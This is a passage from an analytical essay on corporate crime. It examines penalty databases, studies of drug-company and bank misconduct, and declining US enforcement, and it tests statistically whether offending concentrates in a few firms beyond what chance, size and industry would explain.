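| Railroads | $1 billion | 0.1% | 8,834 | 7% |

Each of the big railroads has more than 1,000 entries because the agency that regulates their safety imposes many small penalties. Banks have far fewer cases, but the penalties in each are much larger. The securities and mortgage scandals behind the 2008 financial crisis account for nearly a quarter of the trillion-dollar total. Oil, cars and drugs, the three industries that stood out in Clinard and Yeager's study, all rank near the top by total penalties. Clinard and Yeager left out banks and utilities, so the absence of those industries from the earlier ranking is not evidence that they offended less.

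The money is also concentrated among companies. In the same version of the database, the 100 parent companies on Good Jobs First's list of the most penalised had paid about 78 per cent of the penalties matched to any parent company, and ten of them had paid 37 per cent. But a single episode can put a company on that list. Nearly all of BP's $36 billion comes from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and nearly all of Volkswagen's $26 billion comes from its cheating on emissions tests.

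Mattera and Standaert counted penalties of $1 million or more to find companies that repeatedly get into serious trouble. Six parent companies, all banks, had over 100 each: Bank of America (225), Wells Fargo (169), JPMorgan Chase (167), Citigroup (125), UBS (122) and Morgan Stanley (102). Another 18 had between 50 and 88. Bank of America averaged more than nine of these penalties a year over 24 years.

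### Twenty-six drug makers

The ideal study would choose a group of firms first and then look for each firm's offences, as Clinard and Yeager did. Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) did this for the drug industry in a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA*. They took all 26 drug companies that met their criteria and had spent at least seven years on the Fortune 1000 or Global 500 lists of large companies, and searched for financial penalties for illegal activities from 2003 to 2016.

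They found penalties at 22 of the 26 firms (85 per cent). Under the same assumptions as before, this is about 12.5 per cent a year, ten times Fortune's rate for big business in general. *Research shows price pharmaceutical firms pay for illegal practices*, an announcement from Arnold's university, UNC Charlotte, lists the most common offences as pricing violations, marketing drugs for unapproved uses, and kickbacks. Most of the penalised firms had broken the law in four or more years.

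Fewer firms qualify if only substantial records count. Four of the 22 had at most two settlements each, totalling under $80 million per firm. Excluding them leaves 18 of the 26 firms (69 per cent). Arnold and colleagues also found that 11 firms (42 per cent) had paid more than $1 billion each, and that together these 11 paid $28.8 billion of the $33 billion in penalties. Penalties were somewhat concentrated, but 11 of 26 firms is too large a share to call a deviant fringe, and few firms in the industry had a clean record.

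Arnold drew a more generous conclusion. "Big Pharma is not a monolith", he told The Medical Republic in *Most big pharma firms broke law in last decade*. He contrasted the worst offenders, which were paying billions, with four firms that had no misconduct on record and four that had one or two small settlements, and credited the difference to the firms' leaders. Penalties did range from none at four firms to 27 at GlaxoSmithKline, but the study did not measure leadership. There could be other explanations. A company that sells fewer products to government health programmes, for instance, has fewer opportunities to overcharge them. The four firms without penalties in those 14 years may also have committed offences that were never penalised.

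The study is more useful on deterrence. Only four firms (Schering-Plough, GlaxoSmithKline, Allergan and Wyeth) paid penalties worth more than 1 per cent of their revenue. The other 18 penalised companies paid a smaller share. An agent interested only in money might well accept a penalty of that size if the offence brought in more. The study doesn't show whether it did, because it compared penalties with revenue and not with the proceeds of the offences.

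### Penalties that arrive with an acquisition

Bank of America tops nearly every list in Violation Tracker, with penalties of about $87 billion, more than twice as much as the next company. Two acquisitions help to explain the total. The bank agreed to take over Countrywide Financial, one of the biggest sellers of risky mortgages, and then bought Merrill Lynch, an investment bank, during the 2008 financial crisis. It paid $24 billion in fines and settlements over toxic securities, much of it for lawsuits against those two firms, and another $53 billion over mortgage abuses.

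A buyer usually takes on the legal liabilities of the business it buys, so it may be penalised for conduct that ended before the purchase. Good Jobs First also assigns most cases to the current parent, even where another company owned the business when the authorities imposed the penalty. UBS's total therefore includes cases against Credit Suisse from years before UBS acquired it. Since 2022 the database has also recorded who owned the business when it was penalised, but only subscribers can see this.

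The rule is sensible for a reader who wants to know the record of everything a company now owns, but it distorts measures of how often companies offend. If three banks with 75 large cases each merged, they would count as one bank with 225. The number of offenders would fall and the concentration of offences would rise, even though no bank had behaved differently. Banking consolidated in this way after 2008, when JPMorgan Chase also absorbed Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, so at least some of the six banks' lead over other companies comes from merged records.

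The banks also committed offences of their own, in addition to those of the companies they bought. Bank of America has continued to be penalised long after its acquisitions. *The Trump Administration Discovers Money Laundering* (Mattera, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion fine that the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network imposed on the bank for violating money-laundering rules and economic sanctions. The case concerned suspicious transactions that the bank had failed to report.

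### Settlements without a finding of guilt

Very few cases in Violation Tracker involve a finding that a company committed a crime. Of the 685,000 cases it listed in June 2025, about 2,100 were criminal, and nearly 600 of those ended in deferred or non-prosecution agreements instead of convictions. In the 2024 figures, criminal cases made up 0.3 per cent of all cases but accounted for more than 13 per cent of the total value of penalties.

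Some of the largest sums in the database come from private lawsuits rather than law enforcement. It includes more than 5,000 of these suits, some over harmful products. Johnson & Johnson is among the ten most penalised companies largely because of claims that its talcum powder caused cancer, which it agreed in 2023 to settle for up to $9 billion over 25 years. 3M paid $6 billion to settle allegations that its earplugs had failed to protect soldiers' hearing. A company may settle such claims because it is liable, or because thousands of jury trials would be ruinous even if it won most of them. Either way, such a settlement is weak evidence that the company knowingly broke a rule for gain.

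A stricter researcher could count only convictions, but convicted organisations are mostly small. U.S. federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. Two thirds had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7 per cent (about eight) were listed on a stock exchange. The Commission leaves out deferred and non-prosecution agreements, which the consumer group Public Citizen found go mainly to large companies. Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* counts 17 such agreements in fiscal year 2024, including one with Morgan Stanley over traders' false statements about large share sales and one with eBay, whose employees had harassed and intimidated a couple who criticised the company online.

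The eBay case was serious, but a count of convictions would leave it out, along with a good many others at the companies whose behaviour is in question. Counting settlements overstates offending by an unknown amount, while excluding them understates it, particularly for large companies. For criminal cases, excluding settlements looks like the worse error, because prosecutors bring or threaten a charge before a company signs. There is much less reason to think so for private lawsuits.

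### Prosecutions rise and fall with enforcement

Federal corporate prosecutions have fallen sharply since 2000, when there were 304. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Number of Sentenced Organizations Over Time* shows a fall from 132 in fiscal year 2016 to 80 in 2024, the lowest in three decades, then a rise to 110 in 2025.

Prosecutors' preference for settlements might explain part of the decline, but not much of it. In the four fiscal years of President Clinton's second term, Public Citizen counted 1,001 prosecutions and six deferred or non-prosecution agreements. For President Biden's term, it counted 382 and 74. The combined total still fell by more than half, from 1,007 to 456.

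The counts for 2025 differ even on whether the number rose or fell. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, tracks publicly announced guilty pleas, deferred and non-prosecution agreements, and declinations, in which prosecutors formally decline to bring charges. Its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) counted 74 in the calendar year, down from 104 in 2024, while the Sentencing Commission's number rose. Another law firm, Paul Weiss, found only 34 resolutions of the same general kinds in public records.

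Timing explains some of this disagreement. Courts sentence a company some time after it pleads guilty, so the Commission's 110 for 2025 probably includes many of the pleas that made 2024 a busy year in Gibson Dunn's count. The fiscal year also began almost four months before President Trump returned to office. Gibson Dunn cautioned that it was too early to judge the new administration's effect, because complicated investigations take so long, but it found that the money recovered had nearly halved, from about $8.5 billion to $4.4 billion.

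The cases the government has abandoned are a more immediate sign of weaker enforcement. Bloomberg Law's *White-Collar Enforcement Sinks Under Trump, Group Says* (2026) reports Public Citizen's finding that the administration cancelled at least 162 corporate enforcement actions in its first year and halted 14 more, sparing at least 18 companies $3.1 billion in penalties. By October 2026 the group's count of companies had passed 200, according to the title of its report *Trump’s Cascade of Canceled Corporate Enforcement Against Over 200 Corporations*. *The Coming Regulatory Showdown* (Mattera 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission's penalties for investor-protection violations were the lowest in 18 years. Public Citizen and Mattera both campaign for tougher enforcement, but the cancellations and penalty totals are on the public record.

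A researcher could honestly report a sharp rise or a sharp fall in environmental enforcement, depending on the measure. The Environmental Protection Agency (2026) reported concluding 2,127 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, the most in nine years. *The Laws Still Exist, the Consequences Don't*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, found that the administration had filed only 20 civil environmental cases in court since taking office, less than a third of the number in the same period of 2024. Both findings can be true because concluded cases include many that began under the previous administration, and the agency can settle most matters without going to court.

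The evidence on wages is clearer. *Trump Administration’s Labor Law Enforcement All but Disappeared in 2025*, an article from the electrical workers' union IBEW, reports a Good Jobs First analysis of Labor Department statistics. Federal wage cases fell by 98 per cent, to nine a month, in the administration's first nine months. Employers' behaviour could not plausibly have changed that fast. Mattera also told Corporate Crime Reporter in June 2025 that he saw no comparable fall in cases from American states or foreign regulators, where one would also expect a fall if the companies had reformed.

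Money-laundering cases against banks show the same thing on a smaller scale. Mattera found that federal authorities announced no resolved money-laundering cases against banks in 2025. A study of banks in that year alone would therefore have recorded a base rate of zero. Mattera also found only a handful of modest cases against financial firms in the first half of 2026. Then, from August, the authorities fined UBS $125 million, American Express $350 million and Bank of America $1.2 billion. American Express had failed to properly report about $13 billion of suspected laundering over the previous decade.

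## Whether the clustering of offences exceeds chance, size and industry

Clinard and Yeager found that 38 of 477 manufacturers had 52 per cent of the violations in 1975 and 1976. Chance would have given some companies worse records than others even if all had been equally likely to offend. Large companies also have more opportunities to offend, and some industries have more rules to break. Only the clustering that remains after allowing for chance, size and industry could come from differences in how companies choose to behave, which are what matter for judging acquisitive agents.

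### What luck alone would produce

Clinard and Yeager's published totals make it possible to test the clustering against chance, though the calculations that follow are not theirs.

Suppose that every manufacturer ran the same risk and that the 1,724 violations fell on the 477 firms at random. The average is 1,724 ÷ 477, or about 3.6 per firm. The number for any one firm then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. If the average is m, the chance of exactly n violations is

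e^(−m) × m^n ÷ n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The chance of no violations is simply e^(−3.6), or 2.7 per cent, and 2.7 per cent of 477 is about 13 firms. Adding up the chances of every number from zero to nine gives 99.6 per cent. That leaves 0.4 per cent for ten or more, or about two firms.

The study found 177 firms with no violations and 38 with ten or more. Those 38 firms had 52 per cent of the violations. If chance alone had determined which firms had violations, the 38 firms with the most would have had about 17 per cent.

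Equal risk is therefore out of the question, and the next step is to let the firms' underlying rates differ. The negative binomial distribution does this with one extra number, the shape value k. The smaller k is, the more unequal the rates are. The chance of no violations becomes

(1 + m/k)^(−k)

With a k of about 0.45, the predicted share of clean firms is 37 per cent, which matches the 177 observed. This k implies that the standard deviation of the underlying rates is about one and a half times their average. Because k was chosen to fit the number of clean firms, a better test is how well the model predicts the number of firms with many violations. It predicts that about 11 per cent of firms will have ten or more, while the study found 8 per cent.

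One reason for the mismatch is that violations charged together are not independent events. A single bad inspection could add as many as five violations to a company's total. Cases are a better unit, though still imperfect. There were 1,451 cases against manufacturers, or 3.04 per firm, and a k of about 0.51 now fits the number of clean firms. This k predicts 40 firms with ten or more cases, close to the 38 with ten or more actions.

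| Cases in two years | Firms in the study | Expected if all ran the same risk | Expected if risks varied (k = 0.51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 177 | 23 | 177 |
| 1 | 100 | 69 | 77 |
| 2 | 63 | 105 | 50 |
| 3 | 35 | 107 | 36 |
| 4 | 19 | 81 | 27 |
| 5 | 13 | 49 | 21 |
| 6 to 20 | 58 | 42 | 83 |
| 21 or more | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The varying-risk model fits fairly well, but the study found twice as many firms with more than 20 cases as the model predicts, and fewer with four to 20.

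Cases can also come in groups, as when an agency cites several leaks at one refinery. But chance alone could explain the 177 firms with no cases only if the 1,451 cases came from about 470 separate events, or about three cases per event. That might be true of some refineries, but it is hard to believe of manufacturers in general.

The equal-risk model also fits poorly when minor cases are left out. With 682 serious or moderate cases among 477 firms, it predicts that 114 firms would have none and seven would have five or more. The study found 255 firms with none and 32 with five or more.

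The clustering therefore exceeds chance. But the negative binomial shows only that companies' underlying rates of offending differ, not why they differ. A careful company with a hundred factories could have the same underlying rate as a reckless company with one.

### Large companies have more cases, but not more per dollar

Large manufacturers (sales of at least $1 billion) were 42 per cent of the sample and faced about 71 per cent of the cases. They averaged 5.2 cases each, compared with 2.1 for medium companies and about 1.0 for small ones (in this study, sales of $300 million to $499 million).

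The large companies do not appear to have had more cases per dollar of sales than the others. If small companies averaged $400 million in sales and medium ones $750 million, the large ones made about 80 per cent of all sales and had 71 per cent of the cases, slightly less than their share. The average manufacturer had sales of about $1.7 billion, which works out to about 0.18 cases per $100 million. At that rate the largest company, with sales of more than $45 billion, would have had about 80 cases, but no company had more than 62.

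Clinard and Yeager found the same in their own analysis. Their most consistent result was that larger firms had more violations of every type in raw counts. When they counted violations per $100 million of sales, a firm's size no longer had any effect on its total. They left product violations and oil spills out of this total because only some industries can commit them. In a separate analysis of firms with at least one product violation, larger firms had fewer of these violations per dollar of sales than smaller ones. This result held when they allowed for industry, although they had suspected that it came from comparing giant car makers, which had few recalls for their size, with smaller drug companies, which had many.

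They suggested that smaller firms had poorer quality control. Alternatively, the measure may understate offending by big producers, since it counts a recall of a million cars and a recall of a thousand as one case each. Sales are also a rough measure of the opportunity to offend. The number of factories would be a better measure for pollution, and the number of workers for labour offences.

Earlier studies that Clinard and Yeager reviewed had disagreed about how a firm's size related to offending. Jacob Perez's 1978 study of the thousand largest American industrial companies found that size accounted for most of the explained variation in which firms had offended. Robert Lane had found no consistent pattern in 1953. Small metal firms broke wage laws more often than large ones, but in the New England shoe industry large firms misrepresented their goods more often than small ones.

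Two methods can estimate how much of the clustering comes from size. The first gives every firm in a size band the same risk, equal to the band's observed average. This understates the effect of size, because it treats a company with sales of $1 billion like one with $45 billion. The second attributes more of the clustering to size by making risk strictly proportional to sales. It requires a guess at how sales were distributed among the large companies. The figures below assume a Pareto curve, a common description of company sizes in which a few are far larger than the rest.

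| Assumption | Firms with no case | Firms with ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Same risk for every firm | 23 | fewer than 1 |
| Same risk within each size band | 71 | 8 |
| Risk proportional to sales | about 120 | about 20 |
| What the study found | 177 | 38 |

Size and chance together therefore account for 40 to 70 per cent of the clean records and 20 to 50 per cent of the heavy offenders. The upper figures are probably too high, because large companies' share of cases was slightly smaller than their share of sales.

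### More rules or more rule-breaking

Oil refining, motor vehicles and drugs had far more than their share of cases. Companies in these industries may have been more willing to break the law, or they may only have been subject to more laws and more inspectors. Carmakers, for example, must meet brake safety standards that don't apply to jewellery makers.

One way to tell the two apart is to look at labour and competition law, which every manufacturer has to obey, whatever it makes. If an industry is generally lawless, it should have more than its share of those cases too. The figures below show each industry's share of cases divided by its share of companies, so 1.0 means proportional.

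| Industry | Product | Environmental | Labour | Antitrust and other trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Drugs | 5.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The drug companies look ordinary outside their own specialised field. They had about their share of labour cases and no trade cases, though a proportional share would have been only two or three. Oil refiners were unremarkable on labour but stood out on trade. They also had almost ten times their share of financial cases, but many of these came from special rules on oil and gas transactions. Only the car industry was well above its share under both general laws, labour and trade, and it had some of the largest companies and workforces in the country. The numbers are suggestive at best, because they are small, with only 20 labour cases and eight trade cases against car companies.

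Heavier regulation therefore seems to explain much of the excess in drugs and oil. Breaking a rule specific to one industry is still an offence, and Congress regulates drugs closely because bad ones kill people. But the comparison undermines the inference that a drug company's managers are more inclined to break any given rule than a food company's.

A more recent study of labour offences, *Wage Inequality and Labor Rights Violations* (Marinescu, Qiu and Sojourner, 2021), deals with inspection more directly. It used 214,364 labour cases in Violation Tracker from 2000 to 2019 and divided the number of cases in each industry and local area by the number of workers there, because a high raw count could reflect either a dangerous industry or a big one. Construction had the highest rate of any industry.

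They accepted that a citation depends on workers and inspectors as well as on the employer. A frightened worker may not complain, so an abusive workplace can have a clean record. To check how much this mattered, they separated workplace safety cases that began with a worker's complaint from those that began with an inspection the agency had scheduled. Both kinds showed a similar pattern, with fewer violations where pay was higher. Industries with more citations per worker were also those where more workers reported abuse, bad bosses and physical risks in a national survey. At least for labour law, then, enforcement alone does not explain the differences between industries in these records.

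The cases were also unevenly spread. About 40 per cent of the local industries that Marinescu and colleagues studied had a labour case at some point in the two decades, but only about 8 per cent had one in any given year. If every local industry had faced the same risk each year, about two thirds would have had a case over the period. Differences in size must again explain some of that gap, since a local industry can be a single workshop or half of a city's builders.

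For Clinard and Yeager's manufacturers, the effect of industry can be estimated in the same way as the effect of size. The team assigned 445 of them to an industry, and 148 of these had no case. If all 445 had faced the same risk, about 18 would have had no case. If each had faced the average risk for its industry, the number would have been about 64, or 43 per cent of the actual 148.

Industry matters even more among the companies with the most cases. Eleven of the 12 companies with more than 20 cases were in oil, cars or drugs. But records varied widely within these industries. Five of the 28 oil refiners had more than 20 cases each, while six had none. At the industry's average of ten cases per company, a refiner's chance of having none would be about one in 30,000. Four of the 19 car companies had more than 20 cases each, and seven had two or fewer. Industry alone cannot explain these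 differences, though company size within each industry may explain a good part of them.

### Comparing offenders with other firms

Several researchers have looked for traits that separate offending companies from the rest. Clinard and Yeager tried 21 financial and structural measures of firms and their industries. The best combination explained only 8 per cent of the variation in total violations per $100 million of sales, again excluding product violations and oil spills. For product violations, it explained about a quarter of the variation among firms that had any.

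Some of the other 92 per cent is luck, and some comes from crude measurement. The researchers had figures only for whole companies, but the pressure to break a rule might come from one struggling product line. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute all of the 92 per cent to the character of the companies' managers.

They found that companies in industries of large firms had more violations per dollar, even though a company's own size made no difference. They suggested that a small company among large ones might pick up their willingness to take legal risks. Another possible explanation is that agencies watch those industries more closely.

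Baucus and Near (1991), in *Can Illegal Corporate Behavior Be Predicted?*, studied Fortune 500 companies using event history analysis, which models when an event happens as well as whether it does. They found that larger firms were more likely to offend, as were firms in certain industries and firms that had offended before. Scarce resources raised the likelihood of an offence, but it was highest when resources were plentiful. Offences were also more likely in fast-changing markets. Greater opportunity alone would lead larger firms to offend more, so the result on size does not show that they are less scrupulous. The result on resources is harder to explain by opportunity, and it counts against the idea that companies offend mainly when they are desperate.

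Research on financial fraud suggests something similar. *Financial Prominence and Financial Conditions*, by Jennifer Schwartz and colleagues, compared more than 250 American public companies involved in securities fraud with more than 500 chosen at random. The fraud cases came from Securities and Exchange Commission filings between 2005 and 2013. Prominence, thin profits and strong pressure to grow all predicted fraud. Washington State University's announcement of the findings, *Big name corporations more likely to commit fraud* (2021), describes companies in the Fortune 500 and on the New York Stock Exchange as higher risks. Schwartz had expected to find fraud at firms close to bankruptcy and was surprised that household names were more prone to cheat.

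The researchers chose a sample in which about a third of the companies were fraudulent, so it can't be used to estimate how common fraud is. A more serious problem is that famous companies attract more analysts, journalists and regulators, who may catch frauds that would go unnoticed elsewhere. The results held up when the researchers controlled for undetected fraud, but those controls rely on assumptions about frauds nobody has seen, so they reduce the problem without removing it.

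The most useful comparison for clustering is between serious and minor offences. McKendall and Wagner (1997) examined violations of federal environmental law at 80 American industrial companies. Serious violations were more common at companies in less profitable industries. A firm's profitability, size, complexity, decentralisation and ethical climate, and the concentration of its industry, were related to serious violations only in combination with one another. None of these factors was associated with minor violations.

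A plausible explanation is that minor violations are mostly accidents, which happen to well-run and badly run companies alike, while serious ones depend more on what a company and its managers are like. If so, counts made up mostly of small spills and late forms are a poor measure of willingness to break rules, and serious cases deserve more weight. But 80 companies is a small sample for studying combinations of seven traits, and some of these results could be due to chance. The traits might also affect minor violations too weakly for a study of this size to detect.

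### Luck, size and industry together

None of these studies estimates how much of the clustering Clinard and Yeager found would remain after adjusting for chance, size and industry together. Clinard and Yeager's published tables allow a rough estimate, which starts with the average number of cases in each industry and scales it by company size. Small companies had about 0.3 times the overall average, medium ones 0.7 times and large ones 1.7 times. The estimate assumes that every industry had the same mix of sizes and that any remaining differences between companies were due to chance.

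| | Same risk for all | Adjusted for industry and size | What the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with no case (of 445) | 18 | about 100 | 148 |
| Firms with more than 20 cases | 0 | about 7 | 12 |

On this estimate, luck, size and industry account for about two thirds of the clean records and a little over half of the worst ones. The true shares could be lower, because oil and car companies were larger than most and the method therefore counts some of the effect of size twice. They could also be higher, because the method ignores differences in size within each band, which are enormous among the large companies.

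About 50 companies still had cleaner records than expected, and about five had worse ones. Good or bad management could explain these differences, but so could the number of factories a company owned or how diligent its regional inspector was. Adjusting for industry may also hide some real misconduct, if companies throughout an industry routinely broke the same rule.

Most of the concentration in this two-year count can therefore arise even if all the companies were equally scrupulous. This weakens the view that a few rogue firms break the law while the rest choose not to. Many of the companies with clean records were smaller or less regulated than the offenders, so their records do not show how they would have behaved with as many opportunities to break the law.

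## Whether the same firms offend again

Clinard and Yeager's count for 1975 and 1976 cannot show whether the 38 manufacturers with half of the violations were habitual offenders or had two unusually bad years, because the figures would look the same in either case. A repeat of the study a decade later might again have found 38 manufacturers with ten or more actions each. If companies differ in some lasting way, most of the firms on the new list would also be on the old one. If all companies are equally prone to occasional bad years, only about three would be on both, because each firm on the old list would have an 8 per cent chance of being on the new one.

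Following the same companies for longer can help separate lasting differences between companies from temporary bad spells, and can also show whether a company's record is improving. Lasting differences would mean that some acquisitive agents are much more willing to break rules than others, and that their past records help to identify them. Bad spells would mean that most such agents will break rules when circumstances push them to.

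### Companies followed for five years or more

Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, reviewed 33 studies that covered at least five years of corporate offending, 27 of which followed the same companies throughout. The reviewers borrowed their approach from research on the "criminal careers" of individuals, which asks whether a person offends, how often, in what ways and for how long. Most of the studies examined whether and how often companies offend, and only four grouped companies by the pattern of their offending over time.

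In the American study among the four, *Patterns of corporate life-course offending*, Simpson, Layana and Galvin (2026) followed 3,385 companies from the S&P 1500, a share index that includes medium-sized and smaller companies as well as giants. They counted civil, criminal and regulatory cases of alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive conduct and pollution from 1996 to 2013. Nearly 85 per cent of the companies never or almost never offended, 12.5 per cent offended occasionally, and 2.9 per cent (about 98 companies) offended often, though less often over time. Companies with any cases had between one and 138 each.

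About 15.4 per cent of these companies had at least one case in the 18 years. If the risks were equal and independent, that would be about 0.9 per cent a year, which is surprisingly close to Fortune's 1.2 per cent for grave crimes alone. The rate must be this low partly because Simpson and her colleagues left out product safety and labour law, which made up about half of the violations in Clinard and Yeager's count of manufacturers. Many S&P 1500 companies are also fairly small, or work in industries that handle few pollutants.

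The Dutch chemical industry has a much fuller record. *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) covers 567 companies that hold enough dangerous substances to fall under the European Union's Seveso Directive, which aims to prevent major industrial accidents. Inspectors visit most of these companies every one to three years. Between 2007 and 2021 they inspected them 5,975 times and found 11,079 violations, about 20 per company. Only 6 per cent of the companies had no violations.

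The database records inspections as well as violations, so the researchers could check whether some companies had the worst records simply because they were inspected most. The 11 per cent of companies with more than 40 violations had a third of all violations but less than a fifth of the inspections.

The researchers then used group-based trajectory modelling, a statistical method that groups companies whose yearly figures follow similar paths. Seven groups fitted the data best. Violations per inspection fell over time in four groups, with 51 per cent of the companies, and rose in two groups, with 25 per cent. The remaining 24 per cent stayed at about 1.7 violations per inspection.

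A company's total can hide these differences. One group of 36 companies went from about one violation per inspection to more than five, while another group of 87 went from about five to two. Both groups averaged just over 30 violations per company across the 15 years, so they look about equally bad by total, but by 2021 an inspector had much more reason to worry about the first group. More than three quarters of the companies with the highest totals were in groups that were improving.

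The model had little data on the fifth of companies with only one or two inspections. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had no measure of how serious each violation was. An employee drinking a cup of coffee in a room with dangerous substances counted as one violation, and so did neglect that led to a devastating fire. The study is good evidence that companies' compliance changes over the years, but not good evidence of how many companies committed serious offences.

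Two other studies covered shorter periods. Meester and colleagues followed Dutch inland shipping companies, and Alalehto examined the 70 highest-ranked companies in Sweden.

| Companies | Period | No recorded offence | Most frequent offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,385 American listed companies | 1996–2013 | about 85% | 2.9% offended often |
| 567 Dutch chemical companies | 2007–2021 | 6% | 11% had more than 40 violations each |
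| 4,036 Dutch shipping companies | 2015–2020 | 34% | 10% had 49% of the violations |
| 70 large Swedish companies | 1999–2008 | under 15% | about 7% had more than 30 violations each |

The share of companies with a clean record seems to depend mostly on how closely the authorities look. Dutch inspectors visit nearly every chemical company and record small faults, while the American count includes only cases an agency has opened. In all four studies, though, a small share of companies offended far more than the rest.

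The studies differ on whether the worst offenders stay the worst. Meester and colleagues found a small group of shipping companies whose violations stayed high throughout, but the study covered only about five years. They found no such group when they analysed individual ships instead of companies. In the two longer trajectory studies, the companies with the most violations at the start improved. Most of these data therefore don't fit well with either a fixed minority of rogue firms or the idea that all companies take turns at offending.

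### Lasting traits, or one offence leading to another

Companies that keep offending may differ from others in some lasting way, such as their tolerance for risk. Criminologists call this persistent heterogeneity. Alternatively, one offence may change the chance of another, which they call state dependence. For instance, managers who get away with an offence could learn that cheating is profitable, or a heavy fine could leave a company short of money and tempted to save some by breaking rules. State dependence can also reduce offending, if getting caught makes a company more careful.

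Simpson and Schell (2009), in *Persistent Heterogeneity or State Dependence?*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They collected data on workplace safety violations at 55 American paper, oil and steel companies in the 1990s. Companies with more violations in one year tended to have slightly more in the next (a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect match).

Simpson and Schell then used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company only with its own average and so removes constant differences between companies. The relationship reversed, and a company tended to have fewer violations after a year with more than usual. The estimates were −0.274 for 1993 to 1996 and −0.315 for 1997 to 2000, so each extra violation in one year went with about 0.3 fewer in the next. They concluded that enforcement inhibits later offending and that their evidence challenged the idea of a stable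 underlying trait.

There is a statistical problem with this conclusion. Take a company with 0, 8, 0 and 0 violations in four successive years. Its average is 2, so the bad year is 6 above average and the following year is 2 below. The model treats this as a sign that a bad year leads to a good one, but the average is above zero only because of the bad year. When each company has T years of data and past violations have no effect whatever, the estimate tends to come out at about

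−1/T

If past violations made no difference, the method would produce an estimate of about −0.25 with four years of data per company and −0.33 with three. Simpson and Schell had three or four years per company in each period, and both of their estimates fall between those values.

The model also can't provide evidence against lasting differences between companies, because it removes them before estimating anything else. If anything, such differences would produce a positive relationship that appears when companies are compared with each other but disappears when each company is compared with itself over time. The lasting difference could still simply be how many mills a company owns.

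Repeat violations can also result from how regulators inspect. In Simpson and Schell's data, companies with more violations in one year were inspected more often the next, and more inspections were associated with more violations. Kluin and colleagues note in their review that regulators often return after finding a serious fault to check whether the company has corrected it, and may find others while there. A later violation is then found partly because of the first, even if the company has not changed.

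Other studies in the review suggest that a company's tendency to offend is not fixed. Simpson and Koper (1997), who studied antitrust offences at 43 manufacturers over more than half a century, found that offending fell after a change of chief executive and was higher under chief executives from finance or administration. If changing the chief executive can reduce offending, at least part of the tendency belongs to the people in charge rather than the company. Studies of whether sanctions deter reoffending have had mixed results. Some found less reoffending after criminal sanctions or tougher laws, while two on environmental offences found that sanctions made little difference.

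A company that breaks many kinds of rule is more likely to have a culture that tolerates lawbreaking than one that keeps breaking the same rule, which may lack the expertise to follow it. Very few researchers have studied this. Baucus and Near found that much the same factors predicted different types of offence, with some exceptions for antitrust. Meester and colleagues used Clinard and Yeager's data to score how widely each industry's violations were spread across six kinds of law. The scores ranged from 0.42 in oil refining to 0.95 in metal products, and they judged offending to be varied in most industries. But these scores are weak evidence about individual companies, because an industry's violations can be varied even if each company in it commits only one kind.

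### How many offenders are repeat offenders

Published repeat rates range from about 1 per cent to 100 per cent. At the upper end, *Exploring corporate violations through public data* (Oberheim, Davies and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Burns and colleagues of 50 top Fortune 500 companies in Violation Tracker, all of which were recidivists within five years. These companies averaged 12 violations a year, so this result was to be expected. It is unsurprising for the same reason that 97.1 per cent of Sutherland's companies had two or more adverse decisions.

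The rate is lower when only convictions count. Of the 88 Fortune 500 companies with convictions in Baucus and Near's study, 26 (30 per cent) had more than one.

In October 2021 the Justice Department told prosecutors to consider a company's whole record of misconduct when deciding how to settle a case. The following year, Lisa Monaco said in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* that 10 to 20 per cent of large corporate criminal settlements had involved repeat offenders. Public Citizen's figure for deferred and non-prosecution agreements with large companies, 15 per cent, is in the middle of that range. In foreign bribery cases, 13 of 240 companies (about 5.4 per cent) were repeat offenders.

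| What the rate is a share of | Repeat offenders |
|---|---|
| 50 top Fortune 500 companies, any penalty | 100% |
| 88 Fortune 500 companies with convictions | 30% |
| Large federal criminal settlements | 10–20% |
| Deferred and non-prosecution agreements with large companies | 15% |
| 240 companies in foreign bribery cases | 5.4% |

The Justice Department's figure of 10 to 20 per cent is the share of settlements that involve companies with earlier settlements, so it cannot show what share of companies offend again after settling. Suppose that 100 companies settle criminal cases this year and 15 of them have settled before, which makes the share 15 per cent. If 1,000 companies had earlier settlements, 1.5 per cent of them settled again this year, but if only 50 had earlier settlements, 30 per cent of them did.

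A few companies can also account for most of the repeat settlements. If 99 companies settle once each and one settles 11 times, 10 of the 110 settlements (9 per cent) involve a company that has settled before, but only 1 per cent of the companies are repeat offenders.

The bribery figure is a share of companies, so it comes closer to measuring reoffending. It is probably too low, because it includes companies whose first case was recent and which have had little time to offend again and be caught. It also counts only second bribery cases, so a company that bribed officials and later rigged prices would not be in the 13.

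Even the Justice Department doesn't treat every company with an earlier case as a repeat offender. Under the policy that Monaco announced, prosecutors generally give less weight to a criminal settlement reached more than ten years before the conduct under investigation, or a civil or regulatory one reached more than five years before. They give more weight to misconduct under the same managers. They compare a company in a heavily regulated industry with others like it. And they don't treat a company with a good record as a recidivist for buying one with a bad record, provided it promptly dealt with the problems. These rules are sensible for deciding a punishment, and they would remove some of the inherited penalties that inflate the big banks' records. But a researcher who applied them would find fewer repeat offenders than one who counted every earlier case.

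### The dispute over antitrust recidivism

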